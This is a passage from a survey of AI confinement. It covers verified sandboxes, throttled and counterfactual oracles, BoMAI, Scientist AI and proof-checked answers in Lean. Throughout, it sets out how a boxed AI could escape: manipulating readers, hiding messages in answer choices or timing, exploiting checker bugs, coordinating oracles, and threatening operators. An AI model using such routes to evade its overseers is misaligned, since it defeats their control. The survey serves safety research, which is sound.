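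The undecidability result implies that any filter that never passes a harmful program must also block at least one harmless program. One example is a program that runs the filter on its own text, harms people if the filter passes it, and does nothing if the filter blocks it. The filter must block this program, which is then harmless because it does nothing. Melo and colleagues use the same construction to show that no program can verify the alignment of every AI. But blocking a program that does nothing loses nothing useful. The theorem does not require the laboratory to lose any of the 590, which depend on its tools and on how the assistant writes.

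The laboratory could also require the assistant to supply the proofs, as in proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the checker stays fast because checking a proof is easier than finding one. The assistant still cannot take any safe action whose proof is more complex than the checker allows, and this may well rule out its most original work.

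Alfonseca and colleagues concede that researchers have made progress on other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that a containment checker built this way could at best have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. The cautious filter shows that all of these errors can be harmless. If some are not, a low average error rate gives limited reassurance, because a system that understands the checker may look for programs it misjudges. By contrast, a proof that a program is harmless holds regardless of who wrote the program or why.

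They also observe that people run billions of programs on connected computers, confident "for all practical purposes" that a smartphone app will not set off a nuclear war, though they have no formal guarantee. They doubt that this confidence extends to a superintelligence. Their doubt may be justified, but it depends on assumptions about what such a system would be like, and they acknowledge that computability theory cannot answer the question.

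### Rice's theorem and finite machines

Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the outputs a program gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence as well as to harm, and infer that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

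They describe Rice's theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a machine, which is too broad. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the counterexample of having a particular number of internal states, which can be checked by counting. The theorem also doesn't cover properties, such as speed, that depend on how a machine computes as well as on its output. A chatbot that took a year over every reply would hardly count as intelligent, however good the replies were, so Fox thinks intelligence has not been proved undecidable.

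Containment may also depend on how a machine computes. Fox describes a machine that writes a secret into its memory, erases it and then gives the same output as a machine that never held the secret. Anyone watching the memory could read the secret, so only the first machine leaks, although the two are equivalent for the purposes of Rice's theorem. This is close to Lampson's distinction between legitimate and covert channels. The example doesn't establish that a general test for containment is possible, and Fox suspects that it is not. He also accepts that undecidability follows if harm depends only on a machine's outputs, as in the 2021 paper.

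Melo and colleagues try to avoid undecidability by considering systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer, so it always finishes. If its input is *L* bits long, a tester can in principle try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and judge every output. This makes the problem decidable but infeasible in practice, because a 300-bit input, about 38 letters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

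Melo and colleagues' more practical design checks each answer as the network produces it. A second program, the judge, either approves the answer or replaces it with a stock answer known to be acceptable. This takes extra computing time and can make the system less accurate, since a stock answer is rarely the best one. The design is capability control because it restricts only the system's output, though Melo and colleagues present it as a form of guaranteed alignment. The main difficulty, as they acknowledge, is writing a judge that captures what people want. An agent needs a further restriction because it calls the network repeatedly and is guaranteed to halt only if the laboratory limits the number of steps.

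Gumbau Mezquita replies that finiteness does not remove the obstacle. Checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle, but in the worst case it takes an impractical amount of computation, much as chess is finite but too large to search completely. Checking a property across all finite systems is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. He concludes that no verifier can be sound (never passing a harmful system), complete (passing every harmless one) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time) at once. The cautious filter gives up completeness by rejecting some harmless systems.

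CSER's objection applies to the second half of this reply, since a laboratory has to check one system rather than every finite system. That half of the reply is stronger when the system can rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a broad class of self-modifications, no procedure can determine in advance whether a safety property will survive the next change. A laboratory could stop the assistant after each change and verify it again, which takes working time, or it could forbid such changes and lose any improvement they would have brought.

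### Proving the box sound

All these results concern checking what is inside the box. A laboratory can instead try to prove that the box works, whatever it contains. The box is a single program, which its designers can keep small and write with the proof in mind, so the undecidability theorem is no obstacle. The proof has to show that the box enforces its rules on every program that might run inside, but it need not establish what any of those programs will do.

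The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), which controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. According to seL4's own statement, its developers have proved that the binary code for two families of processor does what the specification describes "and nothing more". They have also proved that no program can change data without permission (integrity) or read it without permission (confidentiality). The proof would apply to an AI running on seL4, however intelligent, as it does to any other program.

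The proof depends on assumptions about everything beneath and around the kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code, in the ARM version, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel properly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.

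The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing channels, in which one program signals to another through how long operations take. One of the strongest available proofs of isolation therefore doesn't cover a leak that Lampson described in 1973. Closing timing channels is partly a hardware problem. Sison (2026) recounts that earlier tests on x86 and Arm processors found some of them "impossible to close", because the processors gave software no way to clear or switch off the features responsible. Researchers have built protections into seL4 and are extending the proofs to cover them. As part of this work, Liang (2025) proved in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* that the kernel's C code stays within its assigned region of memory.

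Verified isolation has also reached commercial cloud computing. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Becker, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that keeps virtual machines apart on Amazon Web Services (AWS) servers. According to AWS, it controls all access to the virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The models and proofs come to about 260,000 lines, and the paper reports that the component is always on by default in one generation of the company's servers. Becker and colleagues plan to extend the work to more functions, including managing some attached devices. A proof of this kind directly addresses the flaws that Babcock and colleagues found in virtualisation products. AWS also leaves the component on for ordinary customers, which suggests that strong isolation between virtual machines need not make them much less useful in everyday work.

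Isolation between virtual machines does not restrict how an agent uses the access it has been given. If the laboratory lets its assistant send email, neither seL4 nor the Nitro component checks the contents. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply proof one level higher, to the software that turns an AI system's requests into actions. They treat the AI as an empty procedure that may return any action from a fixed list of types at any time. They then prove that, whatever it returns, the surrounding software produces only effects that a written policy allows, so a forbidden request has no effect. The proof goes step by step, so it covers every sequence of requests, including those that a superintelligence might choose.

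Moon and Varshney carried out this verification for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, in a programming language whose proofs a computer checks. The verified software would block the harm in HaltHarm, the program used in the undecidability proof, provided that the policy forbids the harmful operation. The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the verified software, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. An agent could escape by exploiting a bug in the operating system or the hardware, such as a Linux kernel flaw they mention that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, so they recommend a sandbox underneath.

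The policy can refer only to the types of action, their details and the state of the system. It can forbid payments above a certain sum or the deletion of files outside one folder, but not deception, because whether a message is deceptive depends on its meaning. The proof by itself does not show that the laboratory has chosen its restrictions well, since a policy that forbids every action would be easy to verify and would leave the assistant useless. The proof also does not protect the people who read the assistant's permitted answers and act on them.

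## Question-answering designs that remove the motive to manipulate

An oracle affects the world only through the answers that people read and act on. Its designers can limit how much each answer contains. They can also design its rewards or training so that it gains nothing by influencing the reader, which adds a small amount of alignment to the confinement.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, argues that a safe oracle is an easier goal than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians and communists would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, but both could agree that a safe oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. Those two requirements are far easier to specify than everything a group of people values.

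### Throttled answers and resets

Throttling limits an oracle to a few fixed replies, such as "yes", "no" and "undetermined". A reset returns the system to its original state after each run, so it keeps no memory between conversations. Throttling makes an oracle only slightly less useful when people want to choose from a list, which takes few questions, but much less useful when they want something new, which takes many.

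| Permitted reply | Bits per reply | Replies to pick one of a million options | Replies to spell out a 100,000-bit design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 20 | 100,000 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | About 1.6 | 13 | About 63,000 |
| A three-digit number | About 10 | 2 | About 10,000 |

Suppose a laboratory has a catalogue of a million compounds and wants the one most likely to work as a drug. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining candidates, so twenty answers are enough, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. An oracle that is reset between questions keeps no record of which candidates are left, so the laboratory has to include them in every question, which is easy to automate.

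If the laboratory instead wants the design of a new machine, and the description takes 100,000 bits (only about 12,500 characters, or a few pages of text), it needs 100,000 yes-or-no answers. At five minutes a question, getting them would take more than four working years. A program could save time by asking "Is the next bit a 1?" over and over, but the laboratory would then receive a long text of the oracle's choosing, which throttling was meant to prevent.

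Longer replies reduce the number of questions people need to ask, but give the oracle more room to hide a message in each reply. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* acknowledges this trade-off. It considers restricting the oracle's input less useful than limiting its replies, because people could not tell how much information each question reveals to the oracle.

Even a very short answer can steer events. If a government asks an oracle which of two vaccines to manufacture, a one-bit answer determines what its factories make for the next year. An oracle that prefers one outcome can bring it about without persuading anyone, by giving a single wrong answer that nobody can check in time. The government can limit the damage by offering only options it would find acceptable, but it consulted the oracle because it didn't know which option was better.

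An oracle with limited output and a motive to manipulate will therefore use whatever bits it can send. According to the companion paper, further research on physical restrictions, which people already understand fairly well, is likely to add little, and work on the oracle's motives is likely to add more.

### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) model a worst case in which at least one message the oracle could send would lead to its release, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle that maximises reward will send such a message.

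Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding an oracle only for answers that nobody reads, so that it gains nothing by manipulating readers. With some small probability, the system withholds an answer from everyone and passes it to an automatic checker, which waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. In all other cases, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before people read its answer. Shutdown alone would also remove the incentive to manipulate, because nothing readers did could reward the oracle any more, but it would leave the oracle with no incentive to answer well.

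Let *F* be the quantity the laboratory asks about, such as a company's profit next quarter, and *o* the oracle's answer. Let *I* be 1 if the answer is withheld and 0 if people read it. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the oracle reports its true expectation. A common choice is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>.

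If the probability of withholding is *p*, the oracle's expected reward is *p* times its expected score when nobody reads the answer. Let *m* be the average value that *F* would take in that case, and *V* its variance. The expected reward is then

−*p* × [*V* + (*m* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>].

The oracle can change only *o*, because an answer that nobody reads cannot affect *m* or *V*. It scores best by setting *o* equal to *m*, which is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody sees the forecast. For a message designed to win its release, the oracle gets no reward if people read it and a low score if they don't, because the message is a poor forecast.

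This proof assumes that the agent maximises exactly the reward it was given and that its answer cannot manipulate the checker. A network trained on this reward might learn some other aim that happened to produce good forecasts during training, in which case the formula would not describe its motives. If both assumptions hold, the laboratory can allow answers of any length, because the design removes the agent's reason to misuse them.

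Armstrong and O'Rourke also built a toy version, in which they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose results depended partly on the forecast. For example, a company might earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction, so a public forecast of 6 produced a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error on withheld forecasts fell to zero during training, but its error on public ones did not, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast.

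With the same numbers but without this design, a network rewarded for accurate public forecasts would do best to predict 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, and announcing that forecast would raise the company's profit by 75%. The network in the experiment was far too simple to manipulate anyone on purpose, so the experiment illustrates the formula but does not test the design against a capable adversary.

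A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it works well as a warning. If the oracle predicts an epidemic and the government prevents it, the forecast was useful even though the epidemic never happened. Such a forecast works much less well for questions about how people will react to it. A central bank that wants to know what will happen once it publishes a forecast learns only what would have happened if it had published nothing.

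The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only on the answers that the laboratory withholds. If the laboratory withholds 1% of answers, a system that needs 1,000 scored answers would take about 100,000 questions. The laboratory can put many questions into one session and have the checker score them together, which gives more feedback per session, but it then loses all of those answers whenever it withholds the session. Withholding half of all answers would speed up learning, but the laboratory would lose the use of half of the oracle's work.

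The need to check forecasts also limits the design's usefulness. The checker must be able to measure the outcome without human help. If the laboratory asks whether a treatment works and the system withholds the answer, somebody still has to test the treatment so that the checker can score the forecast. The laboratory must not ask a second oracle for the withheld answer, because the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. That could bring back the influence the design was meant to remove.

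*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that withholds answers only in the model the system uses for planning. The system works out the best answer for an imagined world where nobody reads it, while in the real world people read every answer. No answers would be wasted, but the laboratory would have to trust that the system plans in the imagined world as specified.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

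Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design combines throttling with a restriction on the reward. The laboratory lists the permitted answers, none of which it believes could lead to the oracle's release, and people always read the answer. The reward depends on what happens next, up to the end of a fixed episode. The oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. If it also cared about later rewards, it could give a series of answers that were harmless individually but harmful together.

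For example, an investor could give the oracle a list of *n* companies and ask whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company finishes in place *r*, the reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst. The oracle's choice might push up the price, but the answer is still right if the same company would have come first anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke call questions with this property "top answer preserving". The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle can then choose what happens and be rewarded for predicting it.

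This design can handle some questions whose answers an automatic checker can't assess. For example, a funder who wants to know which research project on a list is the most promising could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison can rest entirely on human judgement. The funder has to pay for the random project, and the episode lasts until both projects have produced something to judge.

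Its safety depends on the list. For general messages, the laboratory has to guess how long the shortest dangerous message is and keep every message shorter than that. That length depends on how easily people are persuaded and on what they already know.

Combining short answers creates a further difficulty. Suppose the laboratory is confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but its question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. It could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each oracle chooses among 32 messages that the laboratory considers safe, but together they can produce any of 1,024 messages that it has not checked for safety. If neither half can be scored until both have arrived, each oracle may do best by supplying its part of a message that gets both of them released. Resetting a single oracle between the halves doesn't help, because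 the reset copy is in the same position as the second oracle.

The combination is safe if the laboratory can check and reward each half before asking for the next. The catalogue search meets this condition if the laboratory can independently confirm that the chosen half contains the right compound. The condition rules out many of the questions people would most want a superintelligence to answer, because no part of the answer makes sense until the whole has arrived. Armstrong and O'Rourke analysed this design theoretically but reported no experiment with it.

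### A boxed agent in a sealed room

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles answer a question and then stop. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that can hold a longer conversation. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), learns by reinforcement, choosing actions to maximise a numerical reward. A sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would normally have a reason to seize power, since it could then set its own reward to the maximum and stop people from interfering.

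BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI receives zero reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI plans only for the total reward of its current episode.

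Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to leave the room and copy it onto the internet. The operator would have to open the door first, and by then BoMAI would already have received every reward it is designed to maximize. BoMAI therefore gains nothing from power in the outside world, even if it can work out how to get it. It can still try to influence the operator inside the room, because the operator decides the reward.

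This argument is incomplete because BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and it acts on what it believes. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might form a dangerous mistaken belief, such as that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It would then expect to gain if the operator left the room and set off some process that later altered the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits all past experience as well as the correct one does, and no amount of further observation will show which is right.

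Cohen and colleagues therefore build a preference for models that use less memory into BoMAI's initial beliefs. BoMAI considers a vast collection of models of the world and gives each a starting weight proportional to *β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, where *ℓ* is the amount of memory the model uses during an episode and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens can leave that world out of its calculations during the episode. A model in which outside events affect the reward has to keep track of them, which should take more memory. If it uses 20 more units of memory and *β* is one half, its starting weight is about a million times smaller, other things being equal. If *β* is one tenth, the weight is 10<sup>20</sup> times smaller.

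Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events that the agent's own actions caused during the episode. Their main safety theorem concerns the model that BoMAI finds most probable, which is the one it plans with. As *β* approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards this model is always benign. The proof has three steps:

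1. With a small enough *β*, BoMAI very probably stops using models that need more memory than the true one.
2. The models it uses eventually become accurate about the consequences of how it actually behaves.
3. Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one, so only benign models remain.

The last step is a plausible assumption, since simulating a room and its surroundings should take more memory than simulating the room alone. Cohen and colleagues support it with data from a public leaderboard of learning programs, where the better performers used more memory in larger environments. They present this as a sign that the assumption can be tested, but it is weak evidence about the models that a superintelligence would form.

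Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers from the start. To guarantee this, they suggest including every computable model, but BoMAI would then have to simulate the whole world along with a vast number of alternatives, which no computer could do. The same assumption supports a theorem about usefulness, that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over in some early episodes to show it what to do. They expect it to do far better than the mentor but have not proved that.

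The theorem guarantees only that BoMAI is eventually safe, which is a serious limitation. It does not give the episode after which BoMAI is safe, so an agent that tried to take over the world in each of its first million episodes, and never again, would satisfy it. It also does not identify a value of *β* that is small enough. A smaller *β* gives the true model a lower starting weight, because that model needs some memory too, so strengthening the guarantee may slow BoMAI's learning.

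Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the early period. They expect BoMAI to learn very quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, and the mentor can make sure of this in the first episodes. A dangerous plan would require detailed knowledge of the outside world, which BoMAI never observes directly and should take much longer to learn about. This argument is reasonable for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but much less reassuring for one built from a language model, which would start with extensive knowledge of that world from its training text.

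The room also limits what BoMAI can usefully do, because the operator has to give every reward before the door opens. If the task is to propose a research programme, the operator must judge the proposal before anyone has tried it. BoMAI will therefore aim for proposals that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. If one fails, Cohen and colleagues suggest sending in a team that has learned from the failure and asking BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. They consider this kind of deception safe enough to fix by trial and error, because the agent has no interest in the outside world. That seems right for a flawed proof, but a convincing and faulty dam design could kill people even if BoMAI has no such interest.

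BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator rewards it. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room.

BoMAI's designers proved their theorems for an algorithm that cannot run, and they proposed a design for the room. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) presents a later version of the same set-up. The designers hope that engineers who find a practical route to general intelligence can adopt the features that made BoMAI unambitious, with a new analysis to show that those features still work.

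### Scientist AI

The designs described so far start with a reward-seeking agent and prevent the consequences of its answers from affecting its reward. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to avoid building such an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues including Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict without having goals. It could help researchers or act as a guardrail by checking AI agents' actions before they take them. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI.

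*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal case for the Predictor, the central part of the system. The Predictor receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues write that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas they would train the system inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop any preferences.

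Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first, contextualisation, changes the data. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including text in which people scheme or fight for survival, and may pick up those drives by imitation. The Predictor's data would instead record that a certain author wrote a certain sentence on a certain date, and the Predictor would try to explain why. If a company claimed in a report that a drug lowers blood pressure, the data would record that the company made the claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether it is true.

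The other feature, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, is that training takes no account of what the Predictor's answers cause. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers must not favour one version over another because of what happened after they released it. They must not even pick the version whose public forecasts came true most often, since that would reward self-fulfilling forecasts. They can still add what people observe after a release to the data for a later training run, as ordinary evidence.

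Formally, invariance means that swapping futures the system's initial beliefs treat as interchangeable makes no difference. Suppose a number moves up or down by one at each step, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. If up and down are interchangeable, an invariant Predictor cannot draw the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would also have to draw it towards −5 in the same way. It could still draw the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues prove that a perfectly honest predictor is invariant, but concede that invariance is hard to verify from a trained predictor's behaviour.

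Scientist AI avoids two drawbacks of the counterfactual oracle. It doesn't need to withhold answers to learn, and it can forecast a world in which people read the forecast. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy economy, the Predictor could estimate the company's profit after a public forecast of 6, 8 and so on. Separate code, called the scaffold, would then search for a forecast that comes true once published, and find 10.5. If several forecasts would come true, the choice of which to publish determines which future comes about. The scaffold has to make that choice by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm.

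The scaffold also contains the guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a set limit, the guardrail withholds the answer. A lower limit makes the system safer but less useful, because it blocks more harmless answers along with the harmful ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that the approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which may be true of the Predictor's training but not of the guardrail.

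A guardrail that relies on the Predictor's own estimates fails if the Predictor consistently underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an acceptable amount even behind the guardrail. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far they are from the honest ideal, as measured by the training objective. The theorem is

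P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, while the network's settings are still random, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. With the same *R* and a *C* of a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The proof is short because a limit that holds within every band also holds for the average across bands. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is algebraic once one grants that *C* exists, and that the substantive part is the argument that both numbers are small.

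They argue that *C* is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. They illustrate *R* with a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe, large-scale harm, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If one in a hundred Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 mistakes would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

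Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but the estimate of *R* depends heavily on independence. A Predictor that wrongly believed a certain style of conversation to be harmless might make the same mistake with every user. If one Predictor in a hundred held that belief, the share making all 10,000 mistakes could be close to one in a hundred. The guarantee does not cover honest, uncoordinated errors, but a single false belief can produce errors that look coordinated, and these would count towards *R*.

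Researchers cannot compute *C* or *R* directly in practice. They could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The guarantee also requires that the honest ideal be safe behind the guardrail, which takes data good enough to reveal the relevant dangers, and that many individually acceptable releases not add up to an unacceptable risk. The designers must also say what counts as harm. Groups with different values may disagree about which accurate answers an oracle should withhold, which weakens the argument that they could easily agree on a safe one.

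Much of Scientist AI exists only as a specification. The 2026 paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and LawZero proposes experiments to test the main assumptions. LawZero's research page describes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When researchers disturbed a model's internal processing of one sentence, the model could often identify which sentence it was. This result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is being trained, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

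LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic book excerpt from November 2026. The first is to be the guardrail, which would estimate the risk of actions proposed by other companies' AI systems and block those above a threshold. The Predictor would then be part of those systems' confinement. Some of them may try to get harmful actions past it, and Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover questions designed to mislead the Predictor.

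## Answers that can be checked without trusting the system

The counterfactual oracle, BoMAI and Scientist AI are safe only if their designers are right about what the system will try to do. A laboratory can avoid that assumption if it asks only questions whose answers come with evidence that a simple program can check. Mathematics is the clearest case because a formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms, so a program can check it regardless of who wrote it or why.

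### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky and alexei, in *Relevant limited AI*, describe an oracle that may output only proofs of theorems that people have given it (alexei is a username). The procedure has four steps:

1. People write a theorem in a formal language.
2. The oracle, in a shielded box, looks for a proof and passes what it finds to a checker, whose exact code it does not know.
3. The checker tests every step and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.
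4. The checker discards the proof, so people see only the 1 or the 0.

People can trust an output of 1, which means the checker accepted a proof, even if the provability oracle is hostile. The oracle cannot get a false theorem past a sound checker, so it can only supply or withhold a valid proof.

A 0 is much less informative. The theorem may be false, too hard to prove, or impossible to prove from the axioms, or the oracle may have withheld the proof. The laboratory can ask for a proof of the opposite statement, but a second 0 would not show whether the theorem is true.

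*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats such withholding as a potentially fatal obstacle. Suppose the laboratory asks about twenty theorems, all of which the oracle can prove. By choosing which ones to prove, the oracle can produce any of about a million patterns and so influence what the laboratory asks or builds next. It could also signal through how long it takes to answer. To prevent this, the essay proposes releasing every result after a fixed delay and counting a late proof as no proof. To counter withholding, it suggests that people commit in advance to what they will ask after each possible result, which is a severe handicap if they cannot plan their research that far ahead.

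### The checker and the statement

Besides the box itself, the laboratory has to trust the checker and the formal statement of the theorem. Both have caused problems in Lean, the language used for most recent computer-checked mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof. Lean's release notes (2026) describe a flaw, fixed that July, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false. An oracle that found such a flaw could return a 1 to any question.

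A second, independently written checker helps because it is unlikely to have the same bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, also showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in another checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, although he had not seen an AI agent exploit one in Lean without being asked. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one, con-leche, which comes with a proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem.

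Mistakes in the statement are harder to rule out, because no checker can verify that the statement matches what people meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. A natural two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

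That slip is harmless, since nobody can prove the false version, but a slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose the laboratory wants a proof that a program never sends data over a network, and its formal definition of a network leaves out wireless connections. The oracle can supply a valid proof for a program that sends data wirelessly. The checker then outputs 1, and people install the program.

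Experts can catch such errors in a short statement, but some statements are very long. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence when the prover is honest, but much weaker when the prover might have exploited a mistake in the statement.

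### What the proofs of 2026 were worth

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

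The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was the easy part to trust because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it well before there was a proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

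The volunteers also took a precaution that users of a confined oracle would need. Lean files can run code while they compile, so the final checks used an export that contains the proof as inert data. Buzzard had similarly opened an earlier AI-written proof in a sandbox in case the code deleted his files.

That earlier proof was Anthropic's computer-checked version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives its length as 13 million lines, which the company's AI generated in 11 days. Four days after Anthropic announced it, OpenAI published a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, also with a Lean proof. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But checking helps only with what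 the code covers, and according to Buzzard, about 38 of 290 results with Lean code do not state the paper's main theorem in it.

Alpöge and the companies published whole proofs, which other people downloaded, compiled and studied. The results are strong evidence that output can be extremely valuable when nobody has to trust its author, but they are not a test of confinement, because nobody ran these systems as confined oracles.

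A provability oracle would have provided only part of that value. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a trustworthy answer of 1 would have removed the assumption from all of them. A 1 for Fermat's Last Theorem would have been almost worthless, because people had known since the 1990s that it was true. Anthropic added the formal text, including large areas of number theory that, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), it developed along the way.

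The one-bit version would also have discarded the argument. Within a day of Alpöge's release, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by readers of the code, had divided the proof into 14 components and traced the difficulty to a single estimate about sums over primes. The rest of the proof derives the hypothesis from that estimate by fairly well-understood steps. A mathematician who wants to use the estimate elsewhere needs to see it.

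Many mathematicians think the understanding gained from a proof is the part that matters. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics. They hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, which a community reaches through talks, discussion and simplification. They also warn that mass-producing "true/false" statements, which are all that a provability oracle produces, could do damage. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), arguing that what counts as understanding changes and that groups of mathematicians can interpret an AI's proofs afterwards, though they would need the proofs to do this.

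### Releasing the proof without the message

Letting people read the proof brings back some of the danger. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an oracle that chooses among them can hide a message in its choice. The LessWrong essay proposes removing the choice by asking for the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first one if several are equally short.

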